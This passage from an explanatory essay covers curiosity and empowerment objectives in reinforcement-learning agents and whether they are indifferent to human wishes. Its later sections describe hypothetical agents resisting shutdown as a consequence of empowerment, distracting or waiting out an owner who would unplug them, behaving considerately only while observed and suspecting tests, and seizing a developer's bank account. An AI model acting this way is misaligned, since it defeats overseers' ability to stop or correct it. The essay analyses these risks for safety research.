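|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 312 | 164 | 77 | 108 | 28 | 346 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 804 | 747 | 726 | 502 | 417 | 826 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 517 | 457 | 212 | 82 | 105 | 758 |
| Cheetah Run | 698 | 573 | 80 | 1 | 19 | 852 |
| Hopper Hop | 307 | 159 | 30 | 65 | 5 | 163 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 772 | 378 | 21 | 285 | 1 | 781 |
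| Reacher Easy | 849 | 894 | 104 | 612 | 359 | 919 |
| Walker Walk | 893 | 932 | 821 | 29 | 309 | 957 |
| Average | 644 | 538 | 259 | 210 | 155 | 700 |

Plan2Explore's average here is 92% of Dreamer's, compared with 91% on the same eight tasks in the zero-shot test. The earlier 81% average covers a different set of tasks, so it isn't a fair baseline. The practice seems to have let the agent reach a similar level with a third of the total experience.

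The one-step version uses the same disagreement reward as Plan2Explore but scores less than half as high. The prediction-error agent did much better than the one-step version because Sekar and colleagues gave it a network that predicts the error in advance, so it could plan too. On these tasks, planning ahead mattered more than the choice between disagreement and prediction error. None of the tasks included a noisy television, the situation in which disagreement should help most.

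### Goals, resets and robots

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, removed the need for a reward function after exploration. Their agent, LEXA, trains two policies in one world model. An explorer seeks model disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, and an achiever practises reaching situations shown in images the agent has already seen. After training, a user can set a task by giving the achiever an image of the desired result.

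The achiever needs to measure how close it is to the goal. Comparing latent states works for body poses, but it puts too much weight on the position of the robot's arm when the goal is to move an object. Estimating the number of remaining steps works better for moving objects, because moving the arm takes few steps. Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on 40 goal images across four simulated settings, including a kitchen where it moved up to three objects to match one picture. Two rival methods performed poorly even with LEXA's explorer, so varied data was not enough without a good way to learn from it.

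*Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changed how LEXA collects data. Its agent, PEG, uses the world model to find goals from which further exploration looks promising. It travels to one of them, then switches to the policy trained to maximize model disagreement.

These agents normally return to a starting position after each episode, which can take a lot of human work on a physical robot. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) adapted PEG to train with only a handful of resets. The adapted agent explored thoroughly but spent much of its time in places irrelevant to the task. In one task, the exploration policy kept pushing a block against an artificial limit in the simulator, where the block jittered unrealistically.

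The MoReFree agent spends part of its time travelling between the task's starting states and goals, and it also practises these journeys in imagined rollouts. MoReFree and the adapted PEG both beat the earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks, even though some of those methods received task rewards or demonstrations. MoReFree improved on PEG by 45%, 13% and 36% on the three hardest tasks. It did worse when it aimed only at starting states and goals, so it still needed to explore.

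Both agents failed to learn to close a door with a robot arm. Yang and colleagues found that DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 also struggled with this task, even with normal resets and the task reward. An agent without a world model solved it in 200,000 steps. The weakness was probably in predicting how the door moves. Yang and colleagues also warn that more autonomous agents may maximise reward in unexpected ways, and that unsupervised exploration makes their behaviour harder to predict.

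*InDRiVE* (2025) later applied this method to driving. It adds a disagreement reward to DreamerV3 in a traffic simulator, where a driving agent explores without a task before being fine-tuned for specific tasks. A later 2025 paper with the same short title compares disagreement with two rewards based on prediction error, using the same world model and amount of training for each.

Plan2Explore is also still a common baseline. Its results were moderate but fairly even across the twelve tasks that Joseph and colleagues used in 2026. Multiplying its reward by a bonus for variety within an episode lowered its overall score.

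Some recent robot work has gone back to prediction error. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated robot arm for images that it reconstructs badly and for movements whose results it predicts badly. Using the raw prediction error encouraged large, jerky movements, so the paper's system, DySCOVER, compares the error with a learned estimate of its usual level. After 10 million steps, DySCOVER reconstructed new images with 14.5% less error than an agent rewarded only for badly reconstructed images. When the researchers added objects to the scene, DySCOVER moved them by more than 5 centimetres 18.2% more often than the other agent did. The greatest distance it pushed an object averaged 17.9 centimetres, compared with 12.2 for the other agent.

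### The inputs to the reward

At each imagined step, Plan2Explore's reward depends on:

- the current latent state and the chosen action;
- the weights of the five predictors, which depend on the stored images and actions, the random starting weights and the order of training;
- the encoder, which determines what the embedding represents;
- the number of predictors and the scaling factor, which the designers set.

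Plan2Explore computes its curiosity reward without using the next real observation, a task reward or anyone's judgement of the agent's behaviour. People can affect this reward only by changing what the agent observes or changing the program.

Designers can also tie disagreement to a task. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) describes an agent whose intrinsic reward is its world models' disagreement about future task rewards instead of latent states, added to the extrinsic reward. Such an agent would not seek out the machine behind the middle door if all its models predicted the same task reward under every rule. However, this method needs an extrinsic reward to predict, and Plan2Explore's exploration phase has none.

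## Empowerment as an objective

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations where it could cause many different outcomes and tell them apart.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as a substitute for the utility functions that designers otherwise write for each new task. Their examples included a chimpanzee's status, a person's money and the number of moves open to an Othello player, all of which help with many different aims. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

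### Actions as messages

The definition of empowerment comes from communication theory. A sender puts a signal into a channel, such as a telephone line, and a receiver gets a possibly distorted version of it. The mutual information between the sent and received signals depends on the channel and on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each signal, so it depends only on the channel.

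For an agent, the signal sent is a sequence of n actions, A, and the signal received is its sensor reading after those n steps, S. The environment is the channel. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

where the maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to pick its action sequences. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, the empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can reliably produce either of two readings, it is 1 bit.

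Empowerment measures what the agent could do, which may differ from what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the action distribution that achieves the maximum when empowerment is calculated is not the one that governs the agent's behaviour. The agent works out how much it could affect from each state within reach, goes to the one where it could affect the most, and may never use the options it has there.

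The mutual information here is H(S) − H(S | A). Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads this as a combination of variety and control. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible, and the second is small when the agent's actions settle which of them occurs. In a deterministic world the second term is zero. The first is largest when the agent makes all reachable readings equally likely, so

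E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)

### Boxes and mazes

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid. At each step, the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

They then added a box. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers the empowerment of nearby cells, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent's sensor reports only its own position, a box it can push makes no difference, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can observe.

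In a 10-by-10 maze, the agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it started. Cells with high empowerment tended to be close, on average, to all the others. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore often find places that are central to the whole maze, though it can't account for anything beyond those steps.

A longer horizon is not always better. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent looking 100 steps ahead in this maze could reach every cell from any starting cell. Its empowerment would therefore be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another.

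### Empowerment at the three doors

Empowerment scores each door by how much choice the agent would have after going through it. The agent can't affect which image the screen shows. The machine follows its rule whatever the agent does, so the agent's 2 bits of uncertainty about that rule count as noise here, although they counted as information for a curious agent. In the workshop, the agent can choose any of 4 rooms.

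| Door | Entropy of outcome | Entropy once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (screen) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Middle (machine) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Right (workshop) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The agent goes right and the papers survive, but its calculation doesn't take the papers into account. If the machine had a dial with five settings that produced five different results, the middle door would offer log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of empowerment. The agent would then choose the middle door, and the machine would shred the papers.

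The agent must then walk on to one room and stay there, which reduces its empowerment to zero. Staying in the hall would have kept its empowerment higher, but the agent can't do that. Looking two steps ahead from the hall, it can choose between six distinguishable outcomes (the screen, the machine and the four rooms), which gives it 2.58 bits of empowerment.

### When outcomes overlap

Counting states no longer works when an action can have several results. Suppose action A always takes the agent to room 1, while action B takes it to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. If the agent is in room 2, it must have taken action B, but if it is in room 1, it could have taken either action.

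If the agent picks A and B equally often, it ends up in room 2 a quarter of the time. The entropy of the outcome is 0.811 bits, of which 0.5 bits is noise from action B, so the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The agent can raise this slightly by picking B less often.

Researchers usually find the best action probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For each action, the algorithm computes the KL divergence of that action's outcome distribution from the average distribution over all actions, which measures how distinctive the action is. It then multiplies the action's probability by 2 to the power of this divergence, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats.

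| Round | Probability of B | Divergence for A | Divergence for B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 bits | 0.244 bits | 0.317 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

At the limit, both actions are equally distinctive, and changing their frequencies would not help. The capacity is 0.322 bits, compared with 1 bit if both actions were reliable.

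The method has to consider every action sequence. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. It also has to consider every state, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

### A lower bound for large environments

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this enumeration by reversing the question. The mutual information is also H(A | s) − H(A | S, s), the uncertainty about the agent's actions before seeing the result minus the uncertainty afterwards. A neural network called a decoder looks at the first and last states and guesses which actions led from one to the other. Its guesses, q, give a lower bound:

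I(A; S | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S, s)

The bound is exact if the decoder assigns the right probability to every action sequence, and too low otherwise. In the two-room example, with A and B equally frequent, the right probability for A in room 1 is two thirds. A decoder that assigns one half there gives a bound of 0.25 bits instead of 0.311.

Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns from past experience to identify the actions, and the distribution over action sequences shifts towards those the decoder can identify. Another network learns to output the resulting empowerment estimate directly, so the agent does not have to repeat the optimisation at every state.

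Mohamed and Rezende compared the bound with exact empowerment values in environments with at most 400 states. The most empowered places were the same under both measures, and in a two-room environment the correlation between them rounded to 1.00. This is good evidence that the method works in small, static worlds. Nobody could calculate the exact values to check it in the larger environments it was designed for.

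### What the world model supplies

An agent can measure its surprise from what happens to it, but empowerment also depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently. A world model lets the agent simulate these alternatives by starting imagined rollouts from the same latent state with different actions and comparing where they end.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) described an agent that started without knowing how its actions affected the environment. It fitted a statistical model to the transitions it experienced and estimated empowerment by sampling from the model's predictions. They had to assume some noise, because in a continuous world without any, every slightly different action gives a slightly different result, and the agent would count them all as separate options.

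Mohamed and Rezende chose a method without a world model because accurate ones were hard to learn at the time. The model-based versions they tried were less efficient.

When an agent estimates its empowerment with a learned model, the estimate depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a panel has 4 buttons and 4 lamps, each button lights one lamp, and the agent doesn't know the wiring. For any button, the agent assigns each lamp a one-quarter probability of lighting, so its estimated empowerment for one press is 0 bits. Once it has learned the wiring, the estimate rises to 2 bits because it can now choose which lamp to light.

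An agent that relies on its current estimate would therefore ignore the panel, and would need curiosity to press the first button. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity. They say it helps an agent find good places once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, but is "not designed to explore".

### Skill discovery

Several methods for training agents without a task use a closely related objective. The best known is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill label z at random and acts according to a policy that depends on it. A classifier tries to identify the label from the states the agent visits, and the reward is

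r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

This is the same variational bound with a skill label in place of an action sequence. If there are 8 equally likely labels and the classifier always identifies them, the mutual information is 3 bits. The agent reaches this value by making its skills distinct, for example by running forwards under one label and backwards under another. The original definition used fixed action sequences, but an agent following a skill can react to what happens along the way.

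*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that researchers sometimes treat as one. Potential empowerment, the original definition, is the most influence an agent could have from a given state. Effective empowerment is the influence that a particular set of skills actually exerts. The paper compares the agent to a hiker on a mountain. Maximising potential empowerment is like climbing to the peak, where the hiker can choose among many trails, while maximising effective empowerment is like walking down a different trail for each skill.

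DIAYN and similar skill-discovery methods maximise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. They train the agent to use the options it has, but not to seek states with more options. According to Ji and colleagues, nobody has yet maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. The success of skill discovery in such environments is therefore weak evidence about how a large agent seeking potential empowerment would behave.

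### Whether more options help with later tasks

Researchers value empowerment partly because they expect an agent with many options to be ready for whatever task comes next. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for environments with finitely many states. In their setting, an agent learns a set of skills from a given state, then receives a random reward function that favours no state in advance. The average return from its best skill is at least a fixed fraction of the information the skills carry. Like Turner and colleagues' POWER, this guarantee involves an average over possible reward functions.

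This is only a minimum, so the state with more empowerment can still be the worse one. Ji and colleagues give an example that compares a state with two destinations to a state with three. In a numerical version, the agent can reliably reach either of two rooms from the first state. From the second, it can aim for any of three rooms but reaches the intended one only 85% of the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. Each room has an independent random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

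| Starting state | Empowerment | Average reward after choosing the best skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, reliable | 1.00 bits | 0.56 |
| Three rooms, 85% reliable | 0.83 bits | 0.66 |

An empowered agent would choose the first state, although the second is better on average for a task that nobody has set yet.

The connection weakens further in continuous environments. Skills can be perfectly distinguishable and still lead to almost the same place, so a smoothly varying reward hardly differs between them. The connection can also fail completely if the likely tasks depend on something the agent's options do not affect. For example, being able to walk to many cells is of little use if everyone wants the agent to open a jar. This limitation probably matters most outside the laboratory, because people's wishes are seldom spread evenly over all possible states.

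### What empowered agents do

Agents that maximise empowerment tend to stay mobile and avoid traps. Jung and colleagues found that an agent choosing actions for their empowerment balanced a pole from a wide range of starting positions, without any reward for balancing. Doing nothing or choosing badly leads to a state where the agent can no longer affect much. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) trains a policy to maximise the empowerment it accumulates along its whole path.

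Mohamed and Rezende tested agents that looked five steps ahead and received no external reward. One agent, in a maze filling with lava that would reset it, built a wall across a corridor to keep the lava out. In another environment, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door the key opened. A third agent learned to flee a predator that would have sent it to a random location.

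Other people can add to an agent's options too. Jung and colleagues calculated 3-step empowerment in a simulated taxi game with 500 states. It was higher near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was in the car, because picking up or dropping off a passenger gives the agent one more way to change the environment. A taxi driver should go to these places anyway. In the calculation, though, the passenger has the same role as the box on the grid, as something whose position the agent can change.

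When several agents share an environment, their options can conflict. Salge and colleagues describe work by Philippe Capdepuy in which selfish agents sometimes all ended up highly empowered, while in other scenarios one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost some. Some researchers have since tried to build machines that increase people's empowerment instead of their own.

### Curiosity and empowerment in the same worlds

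Mantiuk and colleagues compared the two drives directly. Their main environment was a grid with walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice that made movement partly random. The agent began in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It could reach a larger area beyond the bottleneck by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route. Its possible actions were moving forward, turning left and turning right.

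The experiments used five intrinsic rewards: novelty, information gain, empowerment, and the sum and product of information gain and empowerment. A state's novelty was the negative log of the share of time the agent had spent in it. The first set of agents was tabular, meaning each kept a table of its positions and orientations and counted how often each action led from one to another. Each ran for 10,000 steps, with five repetitions.

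The tabular agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved. The empowered agent never died and never left its starting state. The agent that received the sum of the two rewards had the best ratio of states discovered to deaths. It explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movement there.

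The empowered agent probably stays put largely because its horizon is only one step. In any ordinary cell, its three actions have three different results, even when it faces a wall, because turning changes its orientation. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, almost everywhere. Cells it has not visited score lower because its model cannot yet predict what its actions would do there. An agent with a longer horizon might have left the corner.

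Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the experiment over a million steps with DreamerV3 agents, which had to learn their own latent states from images. This time the empowered agent explored its whole starting room but still did not get through the bottleneck. Combining the rewards helped less than it had for the tabular agents.

The second Dreamer experiment separated danger from randomness by using four kinds of environment, one for each combination of harmful or harmless and deterministic or stochastic. After exploring, each agent attempted tasks in new layouts.

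| Intrinsic reward | Behaviour while exploring | Environments where it transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Least varied observations and actions | Deterministic |
| Information gain | Thorough in deterministic worlds, fixated on randomly moving walls in stochastic ones | Deterministic |
| Empowerment | Stayed in open areas in deterministic worlds, kept moving in stochastic ones | Stochastic |
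| Information gain with empowerment | A compromise between the two | Generally as good as either alone, or better |

The novelty agent explored poorly because its latent states kept changing slightly as its world model trained, which made familiar places count as new. The empowered agent stayed in a "comfort zone" far from obstacles when the world was predictable, but it roamed in stochastic worlds because standing still no longer preserved its options.

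Some of these results reflect how Mantiuk and colleagues had to approximate the rewards. For the Dreamer agent, they approximated information gain as the KL divergence between the latent code it inferred from an observation and the code it had predicted. This is closer to surprise than to information about how the environment works. The fixation on moving walls is therefore a version of the noisy-television problem.

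The Dreamer agent also used a simplified estimate of empowerment, the mutual information under random actions. It did not search for the action distribution that maximises this quantity, so the estimate could be too low. The experiments show that the drives can lead to very different behaviour, but the ranking of the drives could change with better estimates, longer horizons or less artificial worlds.

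### A reward that does not run out

Suppose the building's doors no longer lock behind the agent, so that it can return to each one as often as it likes. Its favourite door pays as follows:

| Objective | Favourite door | Reward on first visit | Reward on hundredth visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Left (screen) | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Information gain | Middle (machine) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment, one step ahead | Right (workshop) | 2 bits | 2 bits |

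An agent eventually runs out of things to learn about a fixed environment, but it keeps its empowerment because it can still choose between actions after learning what each one does. On Klyubin and colleagues' empty grid, an agent rewarded for empowerment receives 5.93 bits at every step. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the discounted sum of its future rewards is always about 2,000 bits, however long it has been running.

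The difference matters when something threatens to stop the agent. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which sets its empowerment to zero. Salge and colleagues conclude that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. A purely information-seeking agent also has to keep running to learn, but it loses nothing by stopping once there is nothing left to find out. An agent that maximises empowerment would lose as much by stopping at any later point as it would have at the start.

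Empowerment is a lasting reward, but the agent need not search for more forever, because empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, or of the number of sensor readings the agent can distinguish. Once the agent reaches the best available state, it has no reason to leave, which is why the tabular agent stayed in its corner. It would have a reason to move again if it found something that gave it more options, such as a key or a box it could push.

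## What it means for an objective to be indifferent to human preferences

An objective is indifferent to human preferences if changing what people want, and nothing else, never changes how it ranks policies. Everything else includes how the environment responds to actions, what the agent observes and what it believes at the start. Call all of this E, call people's preferences u, and let J(π; E, u) be the score that the objective gives to a policy π. The objective is preference-indifferent if, for every E, any two policies π₁ and π₂, and any two sets of preferences u and u′,

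J(π₁; E, u) ≥ J(π₂; E, u) exactly when J(π₁; E, u′) ≥ J(π₂; E, u′)

People's preferences usually affect their behavior, so it is hard to imagine changing u while holding E fixed. Suppose the owner of the papers behind the middle door is abroad and will never find out what happened to them. The machine works the same way and the agent sees the same things whether the papers are rubbish or a life's work.

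### The papers as a test

Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs and on what it expects to observe under each hypothesis. Ensemble disagreement depends on the predictors and the encoder. Empowerment depends on the probability of each outcome given each action. None of these inputs changes when the papers matter more to their owner, so the scores don't change either.

| Objective | Left (screen) | Middle (machine) | Right (workshop) | Choice if rubbish | Choice if a life's work |
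|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Middle | Middle |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 5/3 | 0 | Middle | Middle |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | Right | Right |
| Information gain minus the owner's loss | 0 | 2 or −8 | 0 | Middle | Left or right |

The objective in the last row fails the test because it subtracts the owner's loss from the information gain, which makes its value depend on whether the papers are rubbish (a loss of 0) or a life's work (a loss of 10). The empowered agent spares the papers in both cases, but it would also spare them if the owner badly wanted to get rid of them.

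With the owner absent, the agent in the last row has no evidence about the papers and would have to guess. A wrong guess would lower its score, so it has a reason to look for evidence and act on it. If it reads in a note on the door that the papers are thirty years of research, and believes this, it stays out. The information-seeker can read and believe the same note, but it goes in because it still expects 2 bits from the machine.

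### Responding to people without giving their wishes weight

If the owner is in the building, the owner's preferences can change what the agent does. Suppose an owner who values the papers would notice the agent heading for the machine and unplug it nine times in ten before it learned the rule. The expected information gain would then fall from 2 bits to 0.2 bits. An owner who thought the papers were worthless would let the agent carry on. The agent therefore has a reason to predict what the owner wants, and it may rank its policies differently in the two cases.

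This is causal sensitivity, meaning that preferences alter the scores by altering what people do. An objective gives preferences evaluative weight if they alter the scores even when people's behaviour stays the same. Information gain is causally sensitive but gives preferences no evaluative weight. If the owner goes home after 100 steps and the agent can wait in the hall, waiting is worth about 1.48 bits at DreamerV3's discount factor, seven times as much as going in now. Distracting the owner might be quicker. An agent that gave enough weight to the owner's wishes would gain nothing from either plan, because the papers would matter just as much to the owner when the owner was out of the room.

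Offers of help work in the same way. If the owner promises to show the agent a room full of unfamiliar machines if it spares the papers, the agent will probably spare them, at least until it has seen the room. Jacob Cannell, who runs a computing start-up and writes about AI alignment, makes a similar point about empowerment in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that when an agent is among other agents, much of its control over the future depends on them, so it will tend to seek social status and influence.

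An indifferent agent could appear considerate as long as people can reward or stop it. Cannell expects altruistic and selfish AI systems to pursue similar intermediate goals, and warns that we may not be able to tell them apart by their words and actions alone. Tests in which people seem unable to reward or stop the agent would be more informative, although a capable agent might suspect a test.

### Learning what people want without providing it

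An information-seeking agent can also be curious about preferences. Suppose it thinks the papers are equally likely to be rubbish or a life's work. Finding out which gives it 1 bit of information, and it can get that bit either by asking the owner or by starting the machine and watching the owner's reaction.

An agent in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) has a different reason to ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of this parameter and updates these probabilities by watching the person. Its reward is always the person's actual reward, even while the robot is unsure what that reward is.

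To compare the two agents, suppose the owner assigns a value of 1 to knowing the machine's rule, −10 to losing a life's work, and −0.1 to answering a question.

| Plan | Information gain | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the papers alone and don't ask | 0 bits | 0 |
| Start the machine and watch the owner's reaction | 3 bits | −4 |
| Ask, then start the machine whatever the answer | 3 bits | −4.1 |
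| Ask, then start the machine only if the papers are rubbish | 2 bits | 0.4 |

The CIRL robot asks and follows the answer. The information-seeker rates both 3-bit plans equally, and following the answer would give it 1 bit less on average. It learns exactly as much about the owner's wishes as the robot does, but it has no reason to act on them.

CIRL doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the robot misunderstands how people's actions reflect their wishes, it can become confident of the wrong answer and shred the papers anyway, though this would at least count as a failure by its own objective. Interest in studying humans would give a curious agent a reason to protect them, as some people expect, but would not make it give weight to what they want.

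### What designers build in

Designers' preferences also affect the agent. Designers choose its sensors, which limit what can count towards its empowerment, and they design the encoder that helps determine Plan2Explore's reward. An episode limit makes the agent ignore what happens afterwards, and a reset can undo the damage the agent has done.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* shows how much the choice of where to measure empowerment can matter. If designers measure it at the agent's sensors, a mirror provides a lot of empowerment, because the agent can see the effect of every movement. In a world made of text, a command that repeats the agent's own words would provide close to the maximum. Cannell prefers to measure the agent's influence on the state of the world, which he considers a better formalisation of power. An agent with this objective would not settle for a mirror, but it might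 be worse for the people around it.

A system can therefore reflect its designers' preferences even if its objective is indifferent to them. This explains why curious agents in laboratories seldom cause trouble. A designer who knew about the papers could lock the middle door to keep the agent away from them, without changing its reward.

But the lock protects only what the designer thought of, and the designer may disagree with the owner about what is valuable. It also stays locked if the owner decides to throw the papers away. In the definition, the lock, the sensors and the episode limit are all part of E. Once designers have set these, the agent's ranking no longer depends on what anybody wants, unless people act on their wishes in a way that affects the agent.

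### Indifference and hostility

A hostile objective is not an indifferent one. Suppose an agent's score is

J = information gain + w × (value to the owner)

An agent is indifferent to the owner's wishes when w = 0, gives them weight when w is positive, and is hostile to them when w = −1. For the hostile agent, starting the machine scores 2 if the papers are rubbish but 12 if they are a life's work. This agent has to know what the owner values in order to destroy it, and its ranking of actions can change whenever the owner's preferences do.

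Cannell describes an AI that maximises only its own empowerment as one that "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". Such an agent has no reason to seek out and damage things people treasure. It can still do a lot of harm. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change made without regard to their wishes is more likely to make things worse for them than better.

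### Chess is indifferent too

Most task rewards are also indifferent by this definition. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss ranks its moves the same whether or not its opponent badly wants to win, provided the opponent plays the same moves. Chess programs give us little reason to worry, so indifference is not dangerous by itself.

The objection is right that indifference isn't unique to curiosity or empowerment. But somebody chose the chess reward because they wanted a program that plays chess, so it matches at least one human preference, even though that preference isn't part of its definition. The chess reward also depends only on the result of the game. Nothing behind the three doors affects that result, so each door scores 0 and the agent has no reason to start the machine. An intrinsic reward, by contrast, can come from anything within reach that the agent doesn't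 understand or could learn to control, including other people's belongings.

A task also helps people notice when something has gone wrong. If a chess program starts opening doors, its owner can tell that it is malfunctioning, but the same behavior is expected from an agent instructed to explore. A game of chess also ends, whereas an empowerment objective has no endpoint, and an agent rewarded for information gain may continue until it has tried everything it was unsure about.

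The danger of indifference is a matter of degree. A chess agent with free access to a building might look for more computing power to improve its play, and someone's papers might then be in its way. A curious agent that can act only in a simulated maze won't damage anyone's papers. Indifference is therefore most worrying in an agent that can affect many things and has no task to limit which of them it tries to change.

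### Cannell and Byrnes on innate drives

How much this matters for advanced AI depends partly on whether such systems will have these drives. Cannell debated the question with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms. The debate began in the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), and Byrnes later wrote a post about their disagreements that included Cannell's replies. They use "innate drive" to mean a drive that is in a system's reward function from the start, as opposed to a goal the system learns through experience.

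Cannell argued that curiosity and empowerment, which he mostly treats together, are the main drives behind human intelligence and close to a requirement for human-level AI. He said that the world rarely provides a reward for a task, so an agent needs another signal to learn from. Knowledge and options can provide that signal because they are useful for almost any long-term goal.

This argument shows why the drives would be useful, but not that they are necessary. DreamerV3 found diamonds without a curiosity reward, although its designers rewarded it for reaching milestones. As far as their developers have disclosed, today's most capable AI systems learn mainly from human-made data and from rewards for completing tasks.

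Byrnes agreed that a human-level AI would need some kind of curiosity, but he didn't think its designers had to add empowerment, because a curious agent could work out for itself that resources and options would help it learn. He was more worried that it would be curious about the wrong things. It might spend forever studying the colours of pebbles or running Rule 110, a simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns. So he proposed a second drive to pay attention to people and their language. Cannell thought this unnecessary because empowerment rewards influence over the world, which an agent can't get by running Rule 110 in its head.

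Byrnes's second drive would affect what the agent learns, but it wouldn't make the agent less indifferent to human preferences. An agent rewarded for attending to people would study a distressed person as readily as a contented one, unless the designers also gave it a reason to prefer one to the other.

They also disagreed about people and animals. Byrnes thinks evolution supplied many specific drives, and that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Cannell found this estimate reasonable but thought that simpler drives mattered most. Byrnes objected that a newborn can't calculate which actions are empowering, since this depends on situations it will meet later. In his comments under Byrnes's post, Cannell answered that estimates of empowerment always depend on what the learner knows at the time, so a newborn's would concern its own limbs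 and the sounds it can make.

Cannell gave the example of a cat that avoids a dog it plays with. When the dog pins it down, the cat has few options left, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to being pinned. Byrnes could explain the same behaviour by an innate dislike of being trapped. Cannell also pointed to simulated agents that learned to walk or balance by maximising their options. These agents show that empowerment can produce such behaviour, but animals might learn it in some other way.

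Byrnes and Cannell agreed that curiosity and empowerment would be unsafe by themselves. Byrnes imagined a developer, Alice, who combines curiosity with a reward whenever her bank balance rises. Cannell replied that curiosity and empowerment would be enough to create a powerful AI but not an aligned one, and that designers should never make them its only motivation. He thought Alice's combination would obviously end in disaster too, because once the AI was more capable than Alice, its best strategy would be to take control of the account, and Alice would no longer matter to it. Byrnes agreed but thought there was a good chance that somebody would try it anyway.

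Byrnes and Cannell also agreed that designers could build a capable AI without anything like human empathy, but should include it. Byrnes was less confident that designers would know how. He guessed that human social instincts might consist of about 30 separate reactions, and that Cannell expected closer to five.

Cannell also suggested having the AI maximise people's empowerment instead of its own. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values because people can use their options for whatever they want. There is some evidence that this can be useful. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a language-model assistant trained this way, using only text that people had written. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

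Human empowerment is nevertheless indifferent to human preferences, because the score depends on what people could do and doesn't change when what they want changes. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase another agent's options without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door and kept out of the way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but had a large reward at the end.

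Byrnes raised a similar objection. People gather money and influence partly to spend them, but an AI that always wanted people to have more options later would never want them to spend anything now. It might try to change people so that they no longer wanted to spend what they had. Cannell replied that designers could set a date after which the AI would no longer mind how people used their power. They could also give it a learned model of what people want in the short term, which would bring back some of the value learning that human empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

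## Whether a curious machine would protect people because they are interesting

Cannell and Byrnes agreed that curiosity on its own would be unsafe. Elon Musk and Jürgen Schmidhuber have each argued nearly the opposite, that a very curious AI would leave people alone or even protect them because it would find them interesting. The premises are that a maximally curious AI values whatever is interesting, and that a world with people in it is more interesting than one without.

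### Musk's version

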